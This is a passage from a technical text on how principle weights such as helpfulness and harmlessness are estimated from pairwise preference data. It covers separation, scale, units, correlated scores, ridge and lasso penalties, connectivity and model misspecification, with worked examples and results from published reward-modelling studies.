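Maximum likelihood also fails to give finite weights when the choices look noiseless. Suppose a dataset has two comparisons, and the winner's scores minus the loser's are (1, −0.5) in one and (0, 1) in the other. The weights (2, 1) predict both choices correctly and give the data a likelihood of 0.60. Doubling the weights raises the likelihood to 0.84, and doubling them again raises it to 0.98. The likelihood approaches 1 as the weights keep doubling, so no finite weights maximise it.

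*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) treats the model as a logistic regression and applies the standard conditions for a finite estimate. The data are *completely separated* if some set of weights gives every winner a strictly higher reward than the loser. They are *quasi-completely separated* if no weights do this, but some give every winner a reward at least as high as the loser's, and strictly higher in at least one pair. In both cases at least one estimate is infinite.

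Quasi-complete separation can badly distort a ratio of weights. Suppose raters with weights (2, 1) make 100 choices at d = (1, −0.5), which split 82 to 18, and five choices at d = (0, 1). If all five favour the more harmless response, which happens about 21% of the time, the fit keeps w₁ − 0.5w₂ near 1.5 but raises w₂ without limit, and w₁ rises half as fast. An algorithm that stopped at w₂ = 10 would report weights of about (6.5, 10), and harmlessness would seem to count for more than helpfulness.

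Ford gave the corresponding condition for separate item rewards in 1957. If each comparison is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, a finite, unique estimate exists exactly when the arrows lead from every item to every other, a property called *strong connectivity*. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains why this condition is necessary. If the items can be split into two groups so that the first wins every comparison with the second, doubling the strengths of the first group always raises the likelihood.

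A disconnected graph, such as the one for the four fruit, also fails the condition, and more data from the same pairs cannot fix this. If the graph is connected, the data stay separated forever only if the raters are noiseless. When the true rewards are finite, raters will eventually choose an item from the losing group, and the estimate will become finite.

A typical preference dataset fails Ford's condition because most responses appear in only one comparison, which they either win or lose. If every response had its own free reward, the fitted gaps would all be infinite. Adding covariates to such a model does not help, since *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) notes that the estimate still does not exist when some item has no wins or no losses. Principle weights can have finite estimates because they replace the individual rewards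 and are shared by all pairs, so a surprising choice in one pair limits the weights for every pair.

When the data are separated, the fitting method determines the size of the reported weights. The weights below maximize the log-likelihood of the two-comparison dataset above minus a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖².

| Penalty strength λ | Fitted weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | (2.00, 1.24) |
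| 0.01 | (4.51, 2.91) |
| 0.001 | (7.30, 4.77) |

The size more than triples, while the ratio falls from about 1.6 towards 1.5. Even the ratio depends heavily on the penalty, because the two choices are compatible with any ratio above 0.5. Early stopping has a similar effect. Gradient ascent from zero with a step size of 1 reaches (0.5, 0.25) after one step and (0.91, 0.48) after two, and the weights keep growing for as long as it runs. Butler and Whelan observe that when an iterative fit reaches its iteration limit, it is usually because some estimates do not exist.

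### Raters with different precision

Suppose two raters have the same values and differ only in how consistently they apply them, one with a precision of 1 and the other with a precision of ¼. Separate fits with unlimited data would give weights of (2, 1) and (0.5, 0.25). The second rater's weights may be smaller only because that rater reads less carefully, so they don't show that the first rater cares four times as much about both principles. For the same reason, the harmlessness coefficients that Revel and colleagues reported for two reward models are hard to compare in size, although a difference in scale cannot explain their opposite signs.

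Pooling the choices can distort the ratio of the weights as well as their size. In an extreme case, one rater has fitted weights of (6, 3), the other chooses at random, and each supplies half the data. If the responses in each pair differ by one point on a single principle, the pooled shares are 75% for the more helpful response and 73% for the more harmless one, which imply weights of (1.09, 0.98). The first rater weights helpfulness twice as heavily as harmlessness, but the pooled fit weights them almost equally. Shares near 100% have little room to rise, so mixing in random choices lowers the larger log-odds by more.

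A different kind of comparison, such as d = (1, −2), would expose the problem. Each rater chooses response 1 half the time there, but the pooled weights predict 30%. When raters share the same ratio, the pooled probability still depends only on 2d₁ + d₂, so a researcher who did not assume a logistic curve could recover the ratio from sufficiently varied comparisons.

A different drawback of averaging separately fitted weights is that the most precise raters dominate. If a precise rater has weights of (8, 4) and a noisy one has (0.5, 1), the average is (4.25, 2.5), a ratio of 1.7. Setting both vectors to length one before averaging, in the style of Baharav and colleagues, gives the two scores equal weight. But it gives a rater who chose almost at random as much influence as anyone else, and the result depends on the units of the scores.

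Economists often compare groups by fitting each one separately, then fitting them together with common weights, and then letting the scale of those weights differ between groups. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016) show in *Discrete choice models* that the last step can mislead. In 5,000 simulated datasets, they combined a sample that had real preferences with one that chose at random. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the two shared the same preferences if the scale could differ, because a scale factor near zero makes any weights consistent with random choices. They recommend reporting each group's scale factor and rescaled weights.

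Separating scale from values is harder when each person makes only a few choices and the researcher estimates how weights vary across a population. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* responds to the argument that people differ mainly in scale, meaning that all of one person's weights are larger than another's by the same factor, and it compares models of this kind on ten datasets. Hess and Rose object that such models cannot separate the two sources of variation, because weights that rise and fall together could reflect either differences in scale or correlated values. They attribute the better fit of models with a random scale to more flexible distributions. Their objection does not apply to models that tie scale to something measurable about the respondent or the task, among which they list work by Swait and Louviere from 1993. Even in those models, unmodelled differences in values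 can distort the estimated scale.

### Units

Changing the units of a score changes the ratio of the weights, whereas changing the precision does not. Suppose the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness are (2, 1), and harmlessness runs from 0 to 1. A researcher converts harmlessness to a scale from 1 to 5 by multiplying each score by 4 and adding 1. The added 1 cancels from every comparison, and the difference d = (1, −0.5) becomes (1, −2). The fitted weights become (2, 0.25), the gap is still 2 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, and the model makes the same predictions. But helpfulness now has eight times the weight of harmlessness instead of twice.

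In general, multiplying a score by b divides its weight by b. If b is negative, as when a researcher scores harmfulness instead of harmlessness, the sign of the weight also changes. None of this alters what the raters value, and unlimited data cannot favour one scale over another. (Penalised fits are an exception, like the minimum-norm rule, and their predictions can change with the units.)

Standardising the scores removes this dependence on units. Shen and colleagues subtract each reward's mean and divide by its standard deviation, estimating both on separate data. The resulting weight is the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in that reward. The weight is therefore the same whether harmlessness was scored from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 5, though it still depends on how much harmlessness varied. If another dataset contains mostly innocuous prompts, harmlessness has a smaller standard deviation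 there and so a smaller standardised weight, even if the same raters apply the same values to both datasets.

The choice of standard deviation also matters. Harmlessness might vary widely across a dataset but hardly at all between two responses to the same prompt. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation across all responses would then give harmlessness a large standardised weight, even though it had little influence on the comparisons. The standard deviation of the score differences between paired responses would better reflect that influence.

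### What "twice as heavily" can mean

The simplest reading is that one declared unit of helpfulness changes the reward twice as much as one declared unit of harmlessness. A second reading compares changes of one standard deviation in each score, and a third compares two changes the researcher specifies, such as a one-point rise in helpfulness and a rise from the middle to the top of the harmlessness scale. One could also compare effects on the choice probabilities. Glasgow (2022) lists first differences, marginal effects and odds ratios as common ways to interpret models of this kind.

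The table applies several of these readings to weights of (2, 1), with harmlessness scored from 0 to 1. The standard deviations of the score differences are 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness. Each entry is the effect of helpfulness divided by the effect of harmlessness.

| Reading | Original data | Harmlessness rescored from 1 to 5 | Rater precision halved | Standard deviation of harmlessness falls to 0.1 |
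|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per declared unit | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward per standard deviation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Reward for one helpfulness point against half the harmlessness scale | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Percentage points gained from an even split, per declared unit | 1.65 | 6.12 | 1.89 | 1.65 |

The per-unit reading is meaningful only if the units are stated with it. Someone who reports that helpfulness counts double should also report that harmlessness runs from 0 to 1, and describe a response at each end. The standardised reading describes the raters and the dataset together. It can help explain which principle influenced a particular set of choices, but is a poor basis for comparing raters who judged different material.

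Interpreting the weights through probabilities depends on precision as well as units. Starting from an even split, one extra point of helpfulness raises the choice probability by 38 percentage points, less than twice the 23 points from one extra point of harmlessness. The odds ratio does not double either, since a point of harmlessness multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a point of helpfulness multiplies them by the square of that, 7.4.

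Only the comparison of two specified changes gives the same result in every column. Economists use a version of it when they divide an attribute's coefficient by the cost coefficient to estimate *willingness to pay*, and Hess and Rose describe models that estimate this ratio directly. Precision cancels because it multiplies both coefficients. The units cancel if each change refers to the same actual difference between responses before and after rescoring.

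Stating the exchange this way also makes the claim easier to judge. With weights of (2, 1) and harmlessness scored from 0 to 1, half a point of helpfulness offsets a drop from the top of the harmlessness scale to the bottom. A reader who accepts that helpfulness counts "twice as heavily" might still be surprised by that trade. A researcher can test it directly by showing raters pairs of responses that differ by exactly those amounts.

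## Correlated principle scores

To estimate how raters trade helpfulness against harmlessness, a researcher needs pairs of responses in which the two scores vary separately. Suppose that in every pair, one response is ahead on both principles by the same number of points. Every score difference then has the form d = (t, t), and the reward gap is (w₁ + w₂)t, so the choices identify only the sum of the weights. Weights of (2, 1), (3, 0) and (5, −2) all sum to 3 and therefore predict the same choice probabilities. For example, all three predict that raters will choose a response that is one point ahead on both principles 95% of the time.

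Perfect negative correlation is just as damaging. If every pair compares a full answer to a dangerous request with a refusal, the helpfulness and harmlessness differences might all have the form (t, −t). The reward gap is then (w₁ − w₂)t, so the weights (2, 1), (1, 0) and (5, 4) all fit the data equally well. In general, if the harmlessness difference is always k times the helpfulness difference, the data determine only w₁ + kw₂. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, reach the same conclusion from causal inference, where estimating separate effects requires every combination of features to occur. In their example, complete answers tend to be long, so a dataset may contain almost no answers that are both complete and concise.

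With three or more principles, pairwise correlations can fail to reveal collinearity. Suppose four principles vary independently with equal variance, and a fifth, called "overall quality", is their sum. Its correlation with each of the others is only 0.5. But adding 1 to each of the first four weights and subtracting 1 from the fifth changes no reward gap, so none of the five weights is identified.

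Weights in a theorem from welfare economics are unique only under a similar condition. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if each person and society rank lotteries by expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever everyone in it is, then society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant. The weights are unique only if no non-zero combination of the individual utilities is constant across all the options. If two people have identical utilities, we can infer their combined weight from society's ranking, but not each person's share. Principles correspond to people in this comparison. The main difference is that Harsanyi's condition covers every possible lottery, whereas a preference dataset contains only the pairs that were collected.

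### Score differences and raw scores

Only the correlation between score differences matters, and it can be very different from the correlation between the scores themselves. Suppose easier prompts raise the helpfulness and harmlessness scores of every response by the same amount. If this shared effect has a variance of 9 and each score also has an independent part with a variance of 1, the two scores have a correlation of 0.9 across the dataset. But the prompt effect cancels when raters compare two responses to the same prompt, so the differences are uncorrelated and the weights are easy to estimate.

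Raw scores can also be uncorrelated when the weights are not identified. Suppose a prompt effect with a variance of 1 raises helpfulness and lowers harmlessness equally, while response quality, also with a variance of 1, adds the same amount to both scores. Their contributions to the covariance cancel, so the raw scores have a correlation of zero. Within each pair, however, the prompt effect drops out and the differences in the two scores are identical, so the weights are not identified.

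Because Σ is a second-moment matrix, the relevant correlation is also computed without subtracting the means. It is the average product of the two differences, divided by the product of their root-mean-square sizes. An ordinary correlation will be nearly the same if the responses are numbered at random, but it may differ if the rejected response is always subtracted from the chosen one, since those differences usually have a positive mean.

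### Near-collinear principles

Exact collinearity is rare in practice. When principles are nearly collinear, the weights are still identified but hard to estimate. The Fisher information quantifies this difficulty by measuring how sharply the log-likelihood curves around the true weights. For one comparison with choice probability p, the second derivative of the log-likelihood is −p(1 − p)ddᵀ, so the information from the dataset is the sum of p(1 − p)ddᵀ over all comparisons. When choices are close to even, p(1 − p) is about ¼ and the information from n comparisons is about (n/4)Σ. In large samples, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is approximately the inverse of the information, (4/n)Σ⁻¹.

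Suppose the differences on both principles have unit variance and correlation ρ, so that Σ = [[1, ρ], [ρ, 1]]. Inverting this matrix gives

variance of each weight = (4/n) × 1/(1 − ρ²),

variance of w₁ + w₂ = (4/n) × 2/(1 + ρ),

variance of w₁ − w₂ = (4/n) × 2/(1 − ρ).

At a correlation of 0.95, the variance of each weight is about 10 times what it would be with uncorrelated principles. The variance of the difference between the weights is 39 times that of their sum. These are the standard errors with 10,000 comparisons:

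| Correlation of score differences | Variance inflation | Each weight | Sum of weights | Difference of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.040 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.063 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 0.064 | 0.020 | 0.126 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.142 | 0.020 | 0.283 |

If the correlation is negative, the values in the last two columns swap. A dataset in which the principles often conflict therefore gives a precise estimate of the difference between the weights but an imprecise estimate of their sum.

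Suppose the true weights are 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, which keeps most choices near even. With 10,000 comparisons, the fit will almost always give helpfulness the larger weight if the principles are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.95, the true difference between the weights, 0.1, is smaller than its standard error of 0.126, and about one sample in five would give harmlessness the larger weight. Reducing the standard error of each weight back to 0.02 would take more than 100,000 comparisons.

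The signs of the estimated weights are also unreliable. When the two scores have a correlation of 0.95, the errors in their weights have a correlation of −0.95, so a sample that overstates one weight usually understates the other. With 1,000 comparisons, the harmlessness weight would be negative in about 31% of samples and the helpfulness weight in about 16%. Two teams could collect data from the same raters and reach opposite conclusions about whether the raters like harmlessness, although both would estimate the sum of the weights well.

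For more than two principles, the inflation factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one principle's squared differences that the other principles predict linearly. In the "overall quality" example, suppose the fifth score is the sum of the other four plus independent noise whose variance is one fifth that of a single principle. No pairwise correlation exceeds 0.5, but the variance of the fifth weight is 21 times what it would be without the overlap.

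All these figures assume near-even choices. A comparison with a 95% majority carries only about a fifth as much information as an even one. If both weights are positive, the largest reward gaps, and so the most lopsided choices, tend to occur where both principles favour the same response. Pairs in which the principles conflict therefore supply a larger share of the information. A later section covers how to choose such pairs.

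### How penalties divide the credit

Researchers often stabilize the weight estimates by adding a penalty, which introduces an assumption about how to divide weight between correlated principles. Ridge regression uses the L2 penalty from earlier sections, (λ/2)‖w‖². The lasso uses λ(|w₁| + |w₂|) instead and can set weights to exactly zero.

When two scores are exactly collinear and their weights must sum to 3, a very light ridge penalty selects (1.5, 1.5), the shortest weight vector with that sum. The lasso penalty is the same for (3, 0), (2, 1) and every other non-negative split, so the lasso estimate depends on details of the algorithm, such as which weight it updates first.

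As with the minimum-norm rule, the ridge and lasso weights depend on the units of the scores. If a researcher doubles all the harmlessness scores, ridge gives (0.6, 2.4) and the lasso gives (0, 3), both in the original units, because a principle with larger scores can produce the same reward gap with a smaller weight.

When principles are only nearly collinear, the two penalties distort the ratio in opposite directions. The following weights come from a dataset of 10,000 near-even comparisons where the principle scores have a correlation of 0.95 and the unpenalised estimate happens to equal the true weights.

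| Penalty | Fitted weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.200, 0.100) | 2.0 |
| Ridge, λ = 125 | (0.171, 0.121) | 1.4 |
| Ridge, λ = 1,000 | (0.130, 0.119) | 1.1 |
| Lasso, λ = 250 | (0.149, 0.049) | 3.1 |
| Lasso, λ = 500 | (0.095, 0) | no finite ratio |

Ridge shrinks the weights most in the directions where the data contain the least information. The information is 4,875 along the sum and 125 along the difference, so a penalty of 125 reduces the sum by 2.5% and the difference by half. As the penalty grows, any pair of weights moves towards equality, which a reader may mistake for evidence that raters value the principles equally. The lasso subtracts the same amount from both weights until the smaller one reaches zero. It keeps the principle with the larger estimate, which would be the wrong one in about a fifth of samples. The list of principles it selects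 may therefore omit one that mattered to every rater.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong weights

High accuracy on held-out choices, a common check of fit, does not validate the weights, because very different weights can rank almost every pair the same way. The table shows how often each set of weights gives the higher score to the same response as the true weights, (2, 1), if score differences are normally distributed with equal variances.

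| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Agreement at correlation 0.95 | Agreement at correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 98.3% | 89.8% |
| (1, 2) | 96.6% | 79.5% |
| (1, 0) | 96.6% | 85.2% |
| (0, 1) | 93.2% | 64.8% |
| (5, −2) | 90.3% | 73.1% |

When principle scores are highly correlated, reversing the weights from (2, 1) to (1, 2) changes the preferred response in only 3.4% of pairs. Most of these pairs are close enough that raters disagree about them. If the score differences have unit variance and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reversal lowers accuracy by about a third of a percentage point. A researcher would need roughly 12,000 held-out comparisons for a drop that small to reach two standard errors.

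Psychologists and statisticians described this insensitivity long before anyone trained reward models. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976), Howard Wainer argued that replacing fitted coefficients with equal ones usually reduces predictive accuracy only slightly, provided every predictor has the correct sign. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) reviewed problems such as forecasting graduate students' performance. Equal weights predicted outcomes better than expert judges did, and even weights of random size but the correct sign often matched or beat the experts. Wainer and Dawes saw this as a reason to trust simple formulas, but it is also a reason to distrust explanations based on the fitted coefficients. If random weights with the correct signs predict nearly as well, good predictions are only weak evidence that the fitted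 weights are right.

The insensitivity lasts only while the principle scores are correlated. In the table, the reversed weights agree with the true ones 96.6% of the time when the scores are correlated and 79.5% of the time when they aren't. A researcher who validates a fit on pairs from the original dataset will not see this drop.

### Correlations in current datasets

Published correlations between principles mostly describe raw scores, so they are only a rough guide to the correlations that determine how precisely the weights can be estimated. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness across responses was 0.85 in HelpSteer and 0.943 in HelpSteer2. The other correlations with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 were 0.498 for coherence, 0.181 for complexity and 0.060 for verbosity. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became more important to helpfulness in HelpSteer2 because stronger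 models had made nearly all the responses coherent, with an average coherence of 3.64 out of 4.

If the within-pair differences also had a correlation of 0.943, the variance of the helpfulness and correctness weights would be about nine times higher than with uncorrelated scores, even before allowing for the other attributes. The within-pair correlation could be higher or lower than 0.943, because a correlation across all responses includes differences between prompts. The annotators also rated the two responses to each prompt one after the other, which Wang and colleagues say helped them calibrate the scores against each other.

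In the same dataset, how weight is split between correlated attributes may matter little for ranking. To choose between responses generated for further training, Wang and colleagues combined the predicted scores as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. They chose the weights that best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. If we ignore coherence and assume that differences in predicted scores are normally distributed and as correlated as the human ratings, swapping the helpfulness and correctness weights would reverse the ranking of only about 1% of pairs. Giving all the weight to correctness would reverse about 5%. Weights chosen for benchmark performance are therefore weak evidence that correctness matters more than helpfulness.

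Other pairs of attributes are less correlated. In UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated ratings of several qualities, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a correlation of 0.63 between truthfulness and instruction-following. If the score differences for two principles had the same correlation, the variance of each estimated weight would be about 1.7 times as large as with no correlation, which a moderately larger dataset could offset.

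Harmlessness is harder to assess because many datasets barely vary it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label responses as safe or unsafe in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and the safety-focused PKU-SafeRLHF. It kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which made up 8.0% of 49,388 pairs in HH-RLHF and 16.0% of 43,452 in PKU-SafeRLHF. Its counts imply that both responses received the same label in about 90% of HH-RLHF pairs and 84% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. These ties were mostly between safe responses in HH-RLHF and between unsafe ones in PKU-SafeRLHF. A researcher who coded harmlessness as safe or unsafe would get a difference of zero for every tie and would have to estimate its weight from the remaining 10% to 16% of pairs. A graded score would use more of the data, since one unsafe answer can be much worse than another.

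Some pairs put the two principles in conflict. The same paper describes an HH-RLHF comparison in which the rejected response, a refusal to give out a senator's home address, was labeled less helpful even though it was safer. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) includes single overall preferences as well as separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, which make such conflicts visible. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness labels, 66.5% of safety labels, and 61.7% of single overall preferences. Raters may have agreed less on the overall question because they traded the principles off differently, although clearer instructions for the separate questions could also explain the gap.

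Reward models trained on one principle at a time offer more evidence of conflict. HH-RLHF has one part labelled for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small models on each part and on both together. On the harder of two sets of ordinary instruction-following pairs from AlpacaEval, the helpfulness models picked the better response 95.6% of the time on average and the harmlessness models only 15.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The two kinds of model must have disagreed on about 80% of those pairs. On a set of adversarial pairs, in which the worse response looks superficially helpful, the harmlessness models did better, averaging 64.7% compared with 22.8% for the helpfulness models.

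Such results suggest that the two learned rewards are strongly negatively correlated on some kinds of prompt. They are weaker evidence about the principles themselves, because a model trained on refusals of dangerous requests may have learned to favour refusals everywhere, even though refusing an innocuous request is not especially harmless.

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, found partial agreement instead. For each principle in PKU-SafeRLHF, they trained one language model on the preferences and another on the reversed preferences, then subtracted the second model's parameters from the first's. The resulting vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness had cosine similarities of 0.34 to 0.40 across three base models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. These figures compare changes in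 the models' parameters and can't be converted into a correlation between score differences. Together with Tanwar and Atanasova's results, they suggest that no single correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness holds across datasets, so researchers have to measure it in the comparisons that produced the weights.

### Experiments that vary the correlation

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how correlation between principle scores affects a reward model whose input is text rather than the scores themselves. They labelled UltraFeedback pairs using a known reward, ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following, and built training sets with different correlations between the two scores. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set and on pairs with a negative correlation.

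| Training correlation | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points on familiar pairs and by 6.7 points on shifted pairs. The shifted pairs were harder even for the model trained on uncorrelated scores, so the training correlation explains only part of the gap in the last row. A natural explanation for that part is that the models shifted some of the weight for instruction-following onto truthfulness, as happens with a ridge penalty. But the models' implicit weights were not measured, and the authors attribute the losses to limited data, since the weights remain identifiable unless the correlation is perfect.

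A second experiment varied how closely the rater's objective was tied to the type of prompt. In HH-RLHF, raters judged helpfulness on one set of prompts and harmlessness on another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version that fills in the missing judgements with synthetic labels, and gave their models the rater's objective as an input. When the training data kept the original split, all three model designs scored below 55% accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of objective and prompt, such as harmlessness judgements on ordinary requests for help. Accuracy rose as the training data included more of these combinations. A researcher who pools the two parts of HH-RLHF and fits one set of weights faces a similar difficulty, because the data contain little direct evidence of how a rater would trade off the two principles on the same prompt.

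An earlier study gives an exact formula for a simpler problem. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, imagined two equally common types of user, one who always picks the more helpful response and one who always picks the more honest one. The task is to identify a user's type from a single choice. If the two scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the best possible method errs with probability

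¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

The formula follows from how often the two scores favour different responses. If they do, the choice reveals the type. Otherwise both types make the same choice, and a guess at the type is wrong half the time. The scores conflict in a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of pairs, so the error rate is half the remaining fraction. It is zero at a correlation of −1, 25% at 0 and 50% at 1. At 0.95, the scores conflict in only 10% of pairs and the error rate is 45%.

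The study also trained neural processes, models that infer a user's reward function from a handful of choices. On synthetic data they came close to the theoretical error rate, although they did worse when trained on more correlated scores. On UltraFeedback, with users who cared only about helpfulness or only about honesty, accuracy fell as the sample choices included fewer conflicts. A model trained with conflicts in half the pairs did significantly worse than models trained with conflicts in 75% or 100% of them.

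Conflicts identify an individual's priorities only if the data show which choices came from the same person. Kobalczyk and colleagues also fitted an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the pooled choices of both groups, using only conflicting pairs. Its average accuracy was 50% because the two groups' choices cancelled out.

### Connectivity

The experiments with shifted correlations show that the danger depends on both the pairs in the training data and the pairs the model is later used on. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure, called connectivity, that takes both into account. For any two reward functions the model could learn, they divide the average squared difference between the functions' reward gaps on the compared pairs by the average within-prompt variance of the difference between the two rewards on the test distribution. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. A low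 value means that two reward functions can be almost identical on the training comparisons but differ substantially on the test responses.

For linear rewards, the two functions differ by v·φ, where v is the difference in their weights, and the ratio becomes vᵀΣv / vᵀCv. Here C is the within-prompt covariance matrix of the principle scores in the test distribution. The paper shows that connectivity then reduces to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is Σ itself if C is the identity matrix. Connectivity is zero if a null direction affects the test responses, and close to zero if the dataset is near-collinear.

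Suppose the training differences have unit variances and a correlation of 0.95. If the test responses follow the same distribution, with two independent responses in each pair, Σ is twice C and connectivity is 2, whatever the correlation. If the test differences have the same variances but are uncorrelated, connectivity falls to 0.1. The paper's bound on the squared error in reward gaps is inversely proportional to connectivity, so it becomes 20 times larger. This explains why correlation reduced accuracy on familiar pairs so little in the earlier experiment. The second case applies to anyone interpreting the weights, because a claim that one principle counts twice as much as another covers pairs in which the two principles vary independently.

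A low smallest eigenvalue also weakens theoretical guarantees for reward models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, 2025) prove that a high overall reward guarantees a minimum average score across several attributes. Their proof assumes that the covariance matrix of chosen-minus-rejected features has full rank, and that overall preference is positively correlated with the attributes taken together. The error term in the guarantee contains 1 divided by the square root of the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, so near-collinear features can make the guarantee too weak to be useful. They defend the full-rank assumption partly by noting that modern embeddings usually have more dimensions than the intrinsic rank of the data, but if anything, that is a reason to expect no variation in some directions.

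Besides connectivity, Pukdee and colleagues consider the margin, the size of the true reward gap between two responses, because an error in the estimated gap reverses a ranking only if it is larger than the true gap. In their synthetic experiments, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but it was not always good when connectivity was high. Choosing comparisons to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

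They then trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, using fixed text features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all the models on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, which another reward model had relabelled.

| Training dataset | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
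| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP, a dataset of human preferences between answers on Reddit, had the smallest margins but produced a better model than either of the two safety-heavy datasets. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its higher connectivity. UltraFeedback had fairly high connectivity and the largest margins, and it produced the best model. Four datasets are too few to establish a general relationship, and the ordering is imperfect, since PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF but almost the same accuracy (the 0.8-point difference is within the sampling error).

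The absolute values also don't apply directly to principle weights, because the features were unnamed coordinates of a language model's internal representation. With thousands of such coordinates, some combination will almost certainly vary very little. A researcher with a few named principles can calculate the same quantity from their score differences, with C representing the pairs the claim is meant to cover. The corresponding eigenvector shows which combination of weights the comparisons constrain least.

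## Weights when the model's assumptions fail

Logistic regression returns weights even when raters do not choose according to any linear reward. As Pukdee and colleagues proved, the fit then converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the raters' choice probabilities, with each pair counting in proportion to how often it appears in the dataset. For a linear reward, setting the derivative of the expected log-likelihood to zero gives

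average of (p − σ(w·d)) d = 0,

where p is the raters' true probability of choosing response 1 and the average runs over the comparisons. The model can be wrong about every pair, as long as its errors balance out along each principle.

Changing the mix of pairs in the dataset can change the fitted weights. Suppose every pair differs by one point on a single principle. A point of harmlessness always adds 1 to the log-odds, while a point of helpfulness adds 2 when going from 0 to 1 but only 0.5 when going from 3 to 4. Both helpfulness steps have d = (1, 0), so a linear model must give them the same probability.

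| Share of helpfulness pairs that compare 0 with 1 | Fitted weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) |
|---|---|
| 90% | (1.77, 1) |
| 50% | (1.11, 1) |
| 10% | (0.61, 1) |

The same raters seem to care more about helpfulness in the first dataset and more about harmlessness in the last. Kitch and Shah (2026) prove in *Learning What Evaluators Value* that this kind of reversal can also happen when people give overall ratings instead of choosing between pairs. If the true preferences are non-linear and the sample is unbalanced, a linear fit can make the wrong criterion look more important. They cite a study of kidney allocation in which half of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

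The fitted item rewards also depend on the mix of comparisons. In the earlier three-item example, where raters slightly prefer A to both B and C but strongly prefer B to C, the fit ranks B above A when all three pairs are equally common. If comparisons of A with B make up more than about half the data, with the rest split equally between the other two pairs, the fit ranks A first.

In that example, no set of rewards, linear or otherwise, reproduces the choice probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a suitable reward exists whenever the chosen and rejected responses are statistically independent given the prompt. They warn that datasets may violate this condition if someone creates the chosen response by editing the rejected one. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* instead tests whether the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, as they must if they derive from rewards.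 In 15,001 votes between 32 language models on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, circular patterns made up 4.2% of the weighted squared log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). But the best-fitting rewards lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, so they were a good approximation. This test does not show whether those rewards are linear in any set of principles.

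Stable estimates are not evidence that the model is right. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of choices, one that followed a Bradley-Terry model and one that did not, and designed them so that both had the same closest Bradley-Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted rewards were near that model's rewards in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the choices followed a Bradley-Terry model and 6.6 when they did not.

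### An omitted principle

Suppose raters give one unit of reward for each point of helpfulness, each point of harmlessness, and each 100 words of length, but a researcher scores only helpfulness and harmlessness. If each extra point of helpfulness comes with 100 extra words, two responses that differ by d₁ in helpfulness and d₂ in harmlessness have a reward gap of d₁ + d₂ + d₁ = 2d₁ + d₂. The fitted weights are (2, 1), and the researcher reports that helpfulness counts twice as much as harmlessness, although the raters value them equally.

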